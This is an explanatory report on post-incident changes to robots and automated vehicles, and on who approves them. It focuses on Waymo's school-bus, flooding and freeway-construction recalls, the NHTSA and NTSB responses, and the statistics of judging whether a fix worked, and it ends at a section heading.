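# Changing a robot after it fails, and who should approve the change

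## What can be changed after a robot fails, and who can approve it

A robot is a machine that moves in the physical world under the control of a computer. Robots include factory arms, delivery drones, surgical systems and cars with an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Accidents with robots are rare but not new. Robert Williams, who died at a Ford casting plant in January 1979, was probably the first person killed by an industrial robot, according to Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) in *Robot Accident Investigation*.

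After an injury or a near miss, somebody usually makes a post-incident change, which alters the robot or the way people work with it to prevent a repeat. The change may be made by the manufacturer, which builds the robot, or by the operator, the company or employer that runs it day to day. In a factory these are normally different firms, but Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, fills both roles because it develops its own driving software and runs the cars. The authoriser is whoever has the power to approve a change or the robot's return to service. It can be the manufacturer, the operator or somebody outside both, and people often disagree about which it should be.

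### Four kinds of change

Post-incident changes differ in what they touch:

- Hardware: the manufacturer adds a second distance sensor, or the factory puts a guard around a moving arm.
- Behaviour: engineers rewrite a rule, adjust a parameter such as the minimum following distance, or retrain the model that recognises pedestrians.
- Operating scope, meaning the places, times, speeds and weather in which the robot may work: the operator keeps its vehicles parked in heavy rain.
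- Human procedures: Atlanta's school district told its bus drivers to make sure that a robotaxi has stopped completely before they open the doors, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025).

One accident can call for several kinds of change. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional case in which an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot raises no alarm. The robot had lost its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her flat, and repeated cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors. The fictional investigators recommend two hardware changes, a backup link over the mobile network and better microphones. They also recommend changing the robot's behaviour so that it reports a lost connection to a maintenance engineer instead of to the resident, who had not understood the warning. Finally, they recommend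 a change to human procedures, which is that the cleaner stop using disinfectant on the robot. This is the cheapest change, and they rank it lowest. The ranking makes sense because, without a connection, the robot could not have called for help even if its sensors had worked perfectly.

Reducing a robot's operating scope, for example by keeping it off wet roads, is often the quickest change because nobody has to understand the cause of the failure first. A reduction that lasts only until a proper fix is ready is called an interim restriction. A manufacturer can also update the software of a whole fleet overnight, but any mistake in the update will reach every robot just as quickly. Some laws treat large changes differently from small ones. In Europe, for example, a "substantial modification" to a machine requires a new safety assessment.

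### From the incident to a proposed change

The usual order is to contain the hazard, investigate, design a change, test it, authorise it, install it in stages and monitor the result. In practice, people skip steps or do them in parallel, but checking a case against this list helps show what they left out.

Containment means stopping the robot or restricting it. Stopping is the safe choice for a car about to hit someone, but a halted machine can also be a hazard. In *Handling change during operation*, Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues describe a manufacturing robot that suspends all movement when a person does something unexpected. They observed the most dangerous situations during and after these emergency states. Sometimes a worker could confirm that the problem was over, and the robot carried on with its next task. At other times the workers had to reset the whole cell and restart the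 cycle. In the experiments, this full reset appeared to be the more dangerous way to recover, for example because the arm might have stopped with a load in a space where a person could be standing.

Investigators then work out what happened and why, ideally from data that the robot recorded, and engineers design a change to fit the cause. Engineers can easily go wrong by aiming the change at the visible failure. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) separates the symptom of a driving failure from its mechanism. If the symptom is a collision, the mechanism might be that another vehicle partly blocks the route, the automated car enters the conflict area anyway, and its planning software does not slow it in time. Two collisions can have different mechanisms, so a change that removes one mechanism may leave the other in place.

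### Testing the change

The most direct way to test a change is to replay the incident. Engineers feed the recorded data to the changed software and see whether the car now brakes. This works until the car does something it did not do in the original incident. After that, the other vehicles keep following their recorded paths instead of reacting to the car. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded traffic in 2,636 scenarios where a car departs from its recorded path. In 83.46% of them, at least one collision with the car followed. The paper selected scenarios that require other drivers to react, so this figure does not estimate how often replay misleads in general. It does suggest that replay is an unreliable test of any fix that takes the car off its recorded path.

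Replay has another limitation when the fix is an extra safety monitor that can brake. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and that the answer depends on the model used.

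Simulation deals with the frozen traffic by computing how other road users would respond, though the result is only as good as the model of those road users. It also lets engineers vary the incident, with a different approach speed or a pedestrian a metre further left, to find out whether the fix covers more than the single case on record. It is hard to build variants that reproduce the original failure. In one example from Cao and colleagues, the original failure was a collision with a vehicle in the car's path, but a language model given only the label of the failure invented a scenario in which the car ran a red light. Passing that test would be no evidence that the fix prevents the collision. Supplying the mechanism of the failure as well raised the share of variants that strictly reproduced that mechanism by 6.7 percentage points over the language model alone, which was not statistically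 significant. When Cao and colleagues also counted borderline reproductions, the gain was 10.6 points and significant. They still relied on people to review the outcomes by hand.

Engineers also have to look for regressions, which are new faults, or the return of old ones, caused by a change. In ordinary software a programmer can often concentrate on the parts near the change. That is not enough for autonomous systems, because the effects of a change do not stay local, according to *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of test methods for robots. For example, Waymo's cars had long had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 a software release changed how the system predicts what other road users will do, and some cars then began to pull away past school buses whose red lights were still flashing, as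 Waymo told the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Rerunning every old test after every change is the obvious precaution, but it can take too long. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) describes a suite of 224 tests for two driver-assistance functions, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, that takes 59 hours to simulate. Five updates to those functions can combine into 11 new configurations, and running the full suite on each would take about 650 hours, or 27 days. Engineers therefore choose which tests to run early and which to leave out, and that choice already involves a judgement about risk.

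### Approval, installation and monitoring

Authorisers have no agreed standard for when the evidence is good enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies that test driving systems, found that acceptance rests on a mixture of requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement. The authoriser can release the system, release it with a restricted operating scope, ask for more tests or send it back for redesign. Waymo (2025) applies twelve criteria to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptably low, but concedes that the industry has no consensus on how a company should make that case.

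After approval, a careful manufacturer installs the change on part of the fleet and watches for trouble before extending it, so that fewer people are exposed to the new version while there is little evidence about it. Waymo, for example, rolled out its school-bus correction over 12 days in November 2025. The manufacturer keeps monitoring after the last installation and turns failures in the field into regression tests for the next version.

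In the United States, some of these changes to road vehicles come with a recall, a formal legal declaration to a regulator that a product has a safety defect and will be corrected. The correction, called the remedy, may be a software update, and it may come before the recall. Waymo filed its school-bus recall on 10 December 2025, more than three weeks after all 3,067 affected vehicles had received the new software.

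### Four decisions and who may hold them

Changing a robot after it fails and returning it to service involves four decisions: whether to stop the robot, what to change, whether to allow it back into service, and, perhaps much later, whether the change worked. One company can make all four, or a different party can make each.

| Decision | Who may hold it | What they most need to know |
|---|---|---|
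| Stop or restrict the robot | The machine, through a built-in stop; the operator; the manufacturer; a regulator or court with the power to order it | How likely a repeat is before a fix exists, and how bad it would be |
| Choose the change | Usually the manufacturer; the operator for its own staff and sites; a regulator or court that orders a particular measure; the machine, if it adjusts its own software | What caused the failure |
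| Allow the return to service | The operator or manufacturer, where the law leaves it to them; an independent assessor; a regulator that controls a permit; a court that lifts an order | What the tests showed, and what they left out |
| Judge whether the change worked | Any of the human parties, with the machine's own records as evidence | How many comparable situations have arisen since, and how many failures |

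The manufacturer normally knows the software best, which is a good reason for it to choose the change. But it loses money while the robot is idle, so there is reason to involve someone else in decisions to stop and restart the robot. Outsiders may only be able to ask, however. When robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, the school district asked Waymo to halt service for four hours each morning and four each evening while the company worked on the software. Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined, a district spokesperson said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

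Outside judgement on whether a change worked can also come late. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, opened an inquiry into the school-bus incidents after the recall. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. In the meantime the cars were driving, and the available evidence was mostly whether the fault had come back.

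### Why a quiet period is weak evidence

A rare fault usually goes unseen, whether or not anyone has repaired it. Suppose a car mishandles 1 in every 5,000 encounters with a stopped school bus. Without a repair, it would still have about a 90% chance of handling the next 500 encounters without a failure.

If a robot completes *n* encounters without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the chance of failure at each encounter is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%. The approximation works when *p* is small, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons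 reporting operations with no complications and said it was valid for *n* above 30.

Showing that the car's failure rate is below 1 in 5,000 requires 3/*n* = 1/5,000, or *n* = 15,000 encounters without a failure. A fleet with 1,000 comparable encounters a week would need 15 weeks to reach that number. The earlier 500 failure-free encounters show only that the rate is below 3/500, or about 1 in 167. If one failure occurs along the way, the requirement rises to roughly 23,700 encounters.

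As Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the 95% means that if the true rate were worse than the bound, a run this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It is not a 95% probability that the robot is safe enough. Calculating that probability requires some prior belief about the robot.

Zhao and colleagues also asked how much of a vehicle's safety record still counts after a software update. In their example, a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. They calculate that, given strong prior confidence in the design, this is enough to claim with 95% confidence that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver. If the company then changes the software and an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles carry over in full. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million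 fatality-free miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the original did, because the strong confidence in the original design no longer applies directly to the new one. These are deliberate worst cases, but they show that a little doubt about a change can add millions of miles of testing. They also assume that the old version had a clean record, which a robot that has just hurt someone does not have.

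The rule of three assumes that encounters are independent and comparable, and fleets rarely meet these assumptions. Two hundred passes by one bus stop, on the same route in the same weather, are closer to one test repeated than to two hundred independent tests. Salako and Muhammad describe independence between a monitor's successive decisions as approximate at best. To be comparable, encounters should involve the same software and similar roads, light and traffic. Counting days instead of encounters hides this problem, because three months without a violation prove little if the schools were closed for most of that time.

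Records can also mislead by being too coarse, which can make trust look much easier to regain. A safety monitor, for example, may fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many further correct decisions a monitor would need after one failure to restore an assessor's earlier confidence. In one of their illustrative settings, it needed about 10 trillion when the assessor took account of the type of failure, and around a thousand times fewer when the record didn't specify the type.

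Finally, somebody has to notice every failure. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suspects that the videos of robotaxis passing school buses show only a small share of the cases, because many places have no enforcement cameras on their buses. If only half of all failures are noticed, 15,000 encounters with no known failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 2,500 rather than 1 in 5,000.

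## Waymo and school buses: a fix the company approved itself

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, a sign that swings from the side of the bus while children get on or off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis kept driving past such buses. Waymo found a cause, wrote a correction, approved it, installed it on every affected car and then filed a recall with NHTSA, but its cars continued to pass stopped buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate.

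### How an update made the cars drive on

In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced the behaviour to the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's cars use predictions to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. For example, if a bus is about to pull out and a robotaxi is in its path, the robotaxi should move. With the release's new prediction method, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

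The failure appeared only when the older features acted on the new predictions, so engineers who tested only the predictions could easily have missed it.

With Waymo's correction, a car stays where it is for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, even if the software calculates that the car is in somebody's way. This can work only if the software recognises the flashing lights or extended arm. The same update included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, but Waymo did not describe them, so a later fall in violations would not show which change had helped.

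Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on before the stop arm had retracted. The company found this event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. These descriptions may concern different events, since one car slowed and the other stopped. A television station broadcast a video of the Atlanta car, which led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation (PE25013), the first stage of a US defect investigation, on 17 October. NHTSA wrote in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that other such incidents were highly likely to have happened, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

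### Who approved the correction

Two bodies inside Waymo made the formal decisions. In October, while investigating a rise in how often the cars passed buses with extended stop arms, Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour and wrote new software. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the software as a hotfix, a correction issued before the next scheduled release. The committee also began a comparative analysis of the risk the behaviour posed. Waymo installed the hotfix in stages between 5 and 17 November.

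On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the matter, including figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to conduct a recall. Every affected car already had the new software, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. It produced a public account of the fault, with dates, and a claim about the remedy that NHTSA could later check.

Waymo did not need approval from anyone outside the company for the hotfix. It wrote in the recall report that installation followed "successful validation", but did not give the number of test scenarios or the pass rate. Its engineers may well have tested the change thoroughly, but an outsider reading the report in December 2025 could not have told whether they had.

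Installing the hotfix in stages also left the known fault in the cars still waiting for it. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, the last of them on 14 November, nine days after the rollout began. An interim restriction around school hours would have covered the period until every car had the update.

### What the recall rules require

In the United States, the manufacturer normally decides whether its product has a safety defect. If it decides there is one, federal regulations (Part 573 of Title 49) give it five working days to report the defect to NHTSA, with a description of the fault, the events that led to the decision and the planned remedy. The manufacturer does not need NHTSA's approval before installing the remedy. NHTSA can investigate, and it can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses to conduct one.

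The five days start when the manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists, which may be long after its engineers found the fault. Regulators can argue that a company should have decided sooner. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and its Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December. Counting from 2 December, the deadline was 9 December. The recall report is dated 10 December, but Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a web page that reproduces NHTSA data, lists it as received on 8 December, which would have been in time.

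Waymo owned all 3,067 affected vehicles, so it had no customers to notify or dealers to organise. In an ordinary recall, the owner has to learn of the defect and often has to bring the car in.

Regulators still had some influence over the recall, mainly by asking questions. On 24 November, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at school hours in Austin, whether it had developed a suitable fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). By then the hotfix had been on every affected car for a week. The Safety Board decided on the recall eight days after the email. The email raised the possibility of a recall directly with Waymo, but it may not have been the reason for the decision, because the company had begun its own analysis of the risk in October.

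On 3 December NHTSA followed with a formal demand for information, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed to calculate a failure rate, and when remote assistance staff may let a car proceed past a stopped bus. It also requested a list of relevant design changes made since March 2020 or planned for the following 120 days. A company that fails to answer can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to reply, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

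NHTSA was therefore able to demand a detailed explanation of the correction, but it did so after the correction was already on the road.

### Counting violations before and after the fix

Austin has the best public record of what happened next, because its school district has had cameras on all 519 buses since 2024. A contractor, BusPatrol, filters the footage and sends likely violations to the district's police, who decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner.

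News reports give different totals, mostly because people counted different things on different dates. The lawyer for the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) gave Waymo an early total in a letter of 20 November 2025. District officials later gave reporters higher totals, including those in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. KXAN, a local television station, made its own count, which appears in The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives a separate figure from Atlanta's schools.

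| Who counted | What they counted | Up to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, in its report to NHTSA | Citations that it linked to the recalled fault | 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| The district, in its letter (Austin ISD) | Violations in Austin since the start of the school year | 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| The district, to CBS News | Citations in Austin since the start of the school year | 1 December 2025 | 20 |
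| KXAN, in The Independent | Violations on Austin's bus cameras this school year | 19 December 2025 | At least 22 |
| The district, to Fox 7 Austin | Violations in Austin since the start of the school year | Mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Atlanta's schools, to Blad | Violations in Atlanta since May 2025 | Late January 2026 | 9 |

Blad also gives a figure of 23 for Austin, although her article appeared two weeks after the district had announced its 24th violation.

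At least seven of the 19 violations in the district's letter are missing from Waymo's list of 12 citations. Some of those citations may not have reached Waymo in time. Other violations may have had a different cause, so the hotfix would not have prevented them. Some of Atlanta's violations may also have had a different cause, because Atlanta's count starts three months before the software release that Waymo blamed, though Blad does not give the date of each violation.

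The choice of date also affects whether a violation counts against the fix. Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district complained of five more violations after that letter, but installation only began that day, so some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update. KXAN's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes a November case in which a car stopped for a student and then accelerated before the student had left the road. That was dangerous whether or not the car had the update, but counting from 17 November is a fairer way to judge the hotfix.

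Violations continued after that date. The district reported them on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. In the video from 19 December, a car slowed but did not stop completely while an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin figures neither confirm nor rule this out. The district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week in its November letter. Its count of violations then rose by five in about eight weeks, which included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. If school buses ran for roughly five of those weeks, an unchanged rate would have produced seven or eight violations on average, and five or fewer about one time in four. Waymo has data from every city where it drives and may have had better evidence for its claim, but it did not publish that evidence.

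In January 2026 the company told the Reuters reporter David Shepardson that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. If that means 2,000 a week, the cars would have needed seven and a half weeks to complete the 15,000 failure-free encounters that the rule of three requires for a failure rate below 1 in 5,000, but they went less than four weeks without a failure.

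At 2,000 encounters a week, there would have been about 16,000 between 17 November and mid-January. The four violations with known dates in that period would make the failure rate 1 in 4,000. If there were 5,000 encounters a week, the rate would be 1 in 10,000. Both estimates understate the failure rate, because they count encounters across the whole country but violations in only one city. It is also unclear what Waymo counts as an encounter. If it includes driving past a school bus that is moving with traffic, some of the encounters did not test the fix.

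### The request to keep the cars away at school hours

The district had asked for a halt until Waymo could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, and Waymo had refused. When Waymo announced the recall, it maintained that its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The district's standard was compliance with the law, whereas Waymo compared its cars with human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that the November updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area."

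That may be true, because human drivers often pass stopped school buses. Austin's district had issued more than 7,000 citations to all vehicles by mid-January, and Waymo's 24 are about 0.3% of them. But that share is reassuring only if Waymo's cars made up more than 0.3% of the traffic around stopped buses, and there is no public figure for that. The district's police said that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Comparing Waymo with them is a little unfair, since one company's fleet meets far more buses than one person does. But the complaint about learning is still reasonable, because drivers usually change their behavior after a ticket, and the district had been issuing citations for the same software's driving for months.

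Waymo also pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision, but this is weak evidence of safety. With 24 passes and no collision, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision per pass is about 12%. The real chance was probably much lower because, as Waymo noted in the recall report, the cars' sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working. Yet children were visible in seven of the 22 videos that KXAN counted, and a single failure to notice a child could have caused a collision.

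In early December the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for testing, and Waymo brought two cars for about four hours. Afterwards "they had another two or three violations," he said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo described the work as collecting data on different light patterns and conditions. This suggests its engineers were also concerned about whether the software recognised the signals, which is a separate problem from deciding to drive on after recognising them.

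Restricting the cars' hours would have protected children whichever problem caused the violations. But Waymo would have lost eight hours of service in Austin every school day, with no clear end, since no engineer can guarantee that a car will never break a traffic law. A restriction with a test for lifting it, such as a set number of supervised encounters without a violation, might have been easier to agree on. Waymo has accepted restrictions elsewhere. In 2026 its Field Safety Committee limited freeway driving until engineers had found the causes of a different fault, according to a later recall report to NHTSA. In Austin, the district could ask for a restriction and issue citations, but Waymo decided whether to restrict its cars.

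### A wrong answer from a person in Michigan

The best-documented violation happened after the recall, and the Waymo car involved had at first stopped correctly. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

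The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes how six vehicles passed a school bus, five of them driven by people. The sixth, a Waymo car, stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus before a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the driver behind followed.

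This failure seems to have had a different cause from the one in the recall. The hotfix was meant to prevent cases where a car drives on because its software has calculated that the car is in the way. On East Oltorf Street, the car stopped, the software evidently could not determine whether the signals were active, and a person gave it the wrong information. Even if the hotfix had worked perfectly, it might not have helped, because the new rule only holds a car in place for a bus whose signals are active.

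The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the investigators have. They have established that the agent gave a wrong answer but have not yet determined the probable cause. The right change depends on why the agent got it wrong. If the video was unclear, Waymo could improve the picture or have the car wait whenever an agent cannot see the stop arm. If the agent was rushed or badly trained, the change should be to staffing or training. Waymo could also require two people to agree before a car passes any stopped school bus. That would slow traffic a little, but a delay near a bus full of children does far less harm than a mistake.

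NHTSA had asked Waymo about this weak point in December, about six weeks before the event on East Oltorf Street. It requested the criteria for letting a car proceed and an explanation of how the company changes the remote assistance interface, but a request for information does not oblige a company to change anything.

The NTSB's investigation also covers the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. The agency later added another from 25 March, when a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading children, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The investigators intend to issue safety recommendations when they finish, but the NTSB cannot enforce them, so Waymo or a regulator would again have to decide whether to act on them.

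### NHTSA reopens the question

NHTSA opened the recall query on 6 November 2026 and announced it three days later. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, while the recall covered 3,067. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has publicly explained the difference. The query replaces the preliminary evaluation from October 2025 and is meant to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

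NHTSA opened the query mainly because most of the incidents it identified in the earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the regulator's filing. The filing lists eight citations from Austin, far fewer than the district's own count, and the blog's writer could not explain the gap. Reuters gives 19 violations for Austin in its report on the query, but that is the district's total from November 2025, before most of the later cases.

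The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the fix's installation, while the following year contained perhaps 35 weeks of school. If NHTSA's count covered both periods fully, weekly incidents could have fallen by more than two-thirds and most of the total would still have come after the fix. The fleet may also have grown, and people may have become more likely to report a robotaxi near a school bus. But if the fix had removed the only cause, there would have been almost no later incidents, and there were enough for NHTSA to refer to "a large number" overall.

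NHTSA had already questioned a Tesla software remedy in this way. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update with stronger warnings and checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, citing crashes in cars that already had the update and its own early tests of updated cars. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse. The question with Tesla was whether the new warnings were strong enough to change drivers' behavior. With Waymo, some violations may also have had causes that the update did not address.

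In response to the new query, Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. It also supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to self-driving software that a company can keep updating, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, a report on the French-language motoring site EcoloAuto. If a recall names one version of the software and the company replaces it every few weeks, investigators may be assessing a remedy that has since changed. The improvement since March could be real but have little to do with the November 2025 hotfix.

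The quiet period is stronger evidence than the winter one because it includes about 20 weeks of school. At 2,000 encounters a week, that makes 40,000 encounters. If there had been no failures, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 13,000. However, Waymo's claim is about citations, and not every failure leads to one. Its first known event, on 22 September 2025, didn't, and a car is unlikely to be cited for passing a bus that has no camera. If only one failure in four led to a citation, the bound would rise to about 1 in 3,300. Waymo could provide much stronger evidence from its own records by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have met since March and how many they passed.

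## Waymo, flooded roads and freeway works: restrictions while a fix is made

Waymo refused to keep its cars off Austin's roads at school hours, but it restricted them quickly after other failures. In April 2026 one of its robotaxis drove into floodwater in Texas, and the company reduced the fleet's operating scope the same day. In May, after seven cars drove into roadworks near San Francisco, it paused freeway rides. The cars returned to freeways in June with new software, but by October they were entering closed lanes again. In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways and required its own approval before they could return.

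### Keeping cars away from floods

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the event in San Antonio. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed the car and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

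That fault is probably hard to correct. A car that stopped for every puddle would block traffic in any rainstorm, and stopping on a fast road is dangerous too, so the software needs to judge the water's depth from its surface. Waymo could restrict the cars without solving this problem. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

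A restriction like this makes a car encounter the hazard less often but doesn't change its chance of failing when it does. If the limits prevent 90% of encounters with flooded roads, they also prevent about 90% of the failures. The remaining encounters are the ones nobody predicted, such as a burst water main on a dry day. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after robotaxis entered flooded streets, so its limits may have missed some floods.

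Waymo's Safety Board decided on 24 April to recall 3,791 vehicles, all of which had received the restrictions four days earlier. Waymo defined the recalled product as its driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", which treats the operating scope like a replaceable part of the product.

NHTSA accepted the restrictions only as an interim remedy. The "Remedy Not Supplied" section of its 11 May letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. The letter set no deadline, and it is unclear whether Waymo has since filed a final remedy. If it hasn't, the public has no account of what will replace the restrictions or what evidence would justify lifting them.

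### Two ways into a closed freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. On 11 April 2026 a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more cars did the same. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its cars' information about closures and their response to them. Road authorities had planned these works, so better information could plausibly have kept the cars out.

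On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes differently, by driving between the cones that separated their own lane from the closed one. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It did not describe those hazards, but a car might, for example, move away from a slow lorry into a closed lane.

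The symptom was the same in both places, but the mechanism differed. Marking a closed ramp on the map can stop a car from taking it, but does much less to stop a car already on an open part of the freeway from moving over into a closed part.

One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that during a ride in May he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and then the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

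The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. This was less disruptive for Waymo than the restriction Austin's school district had wanted, because the cars could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, if more slowly. The Safety Board took longer to act. It asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

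### What the June update changed

In the first public version of its recall report, dated 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" in a single sentence. NHTSA replied the same day with *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), describing the freeway restriction as the interim measure and the remedy as still under development. Unlike in its letter about the floods, NHTSA did not demand an amended report, so it apparently found the one-sentence promise sufficient.

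Waymo nevertheless amended the report on 2 July and described the changes in more detail:

- Recognition: the software became better at identifying freeway construction zones.
- Priority: the software gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards.
- Speed: a car slowed down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone.
- Emergency vehicles: a car that might be in a construction zone responded better to them.
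- Operations: Waymo improved how it identified planned closures, and gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

The changes to speed and remote assistance matter only once a car is in a construction zone, or may be in one. Including them was sensible because the recognition software was unlikely to become perfect. But slowing down can cause a regression, since the car may brake in fast traffic if the software misidentifies an open lane as a construction zone.

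Waymo installed the update between 16 and 29 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, before every car had the new software. It did not say whether it kept cars without the update off freeways. News reports give later dates. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the first return, in Phoenix, to 29 July. The company may have begun with test drives and admitted passengers later, which would explain the different dates.

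Waymo set the condition for ending the pause and decided that it had met that condition. The recall report contains no test results and no count of the construction zones that updated cars had passed correctly. The pause had made such evidence harder to collect, because a driverless car that stays off freeways never encounters a freeway closure. A month without an incident during such a restriction is therefore not evidence that the software has improved. Waymo had to rely on simulation, test tracks or cars with a person behind the wheel, and it did not disclose how much of each it used.

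### Closed lanes again

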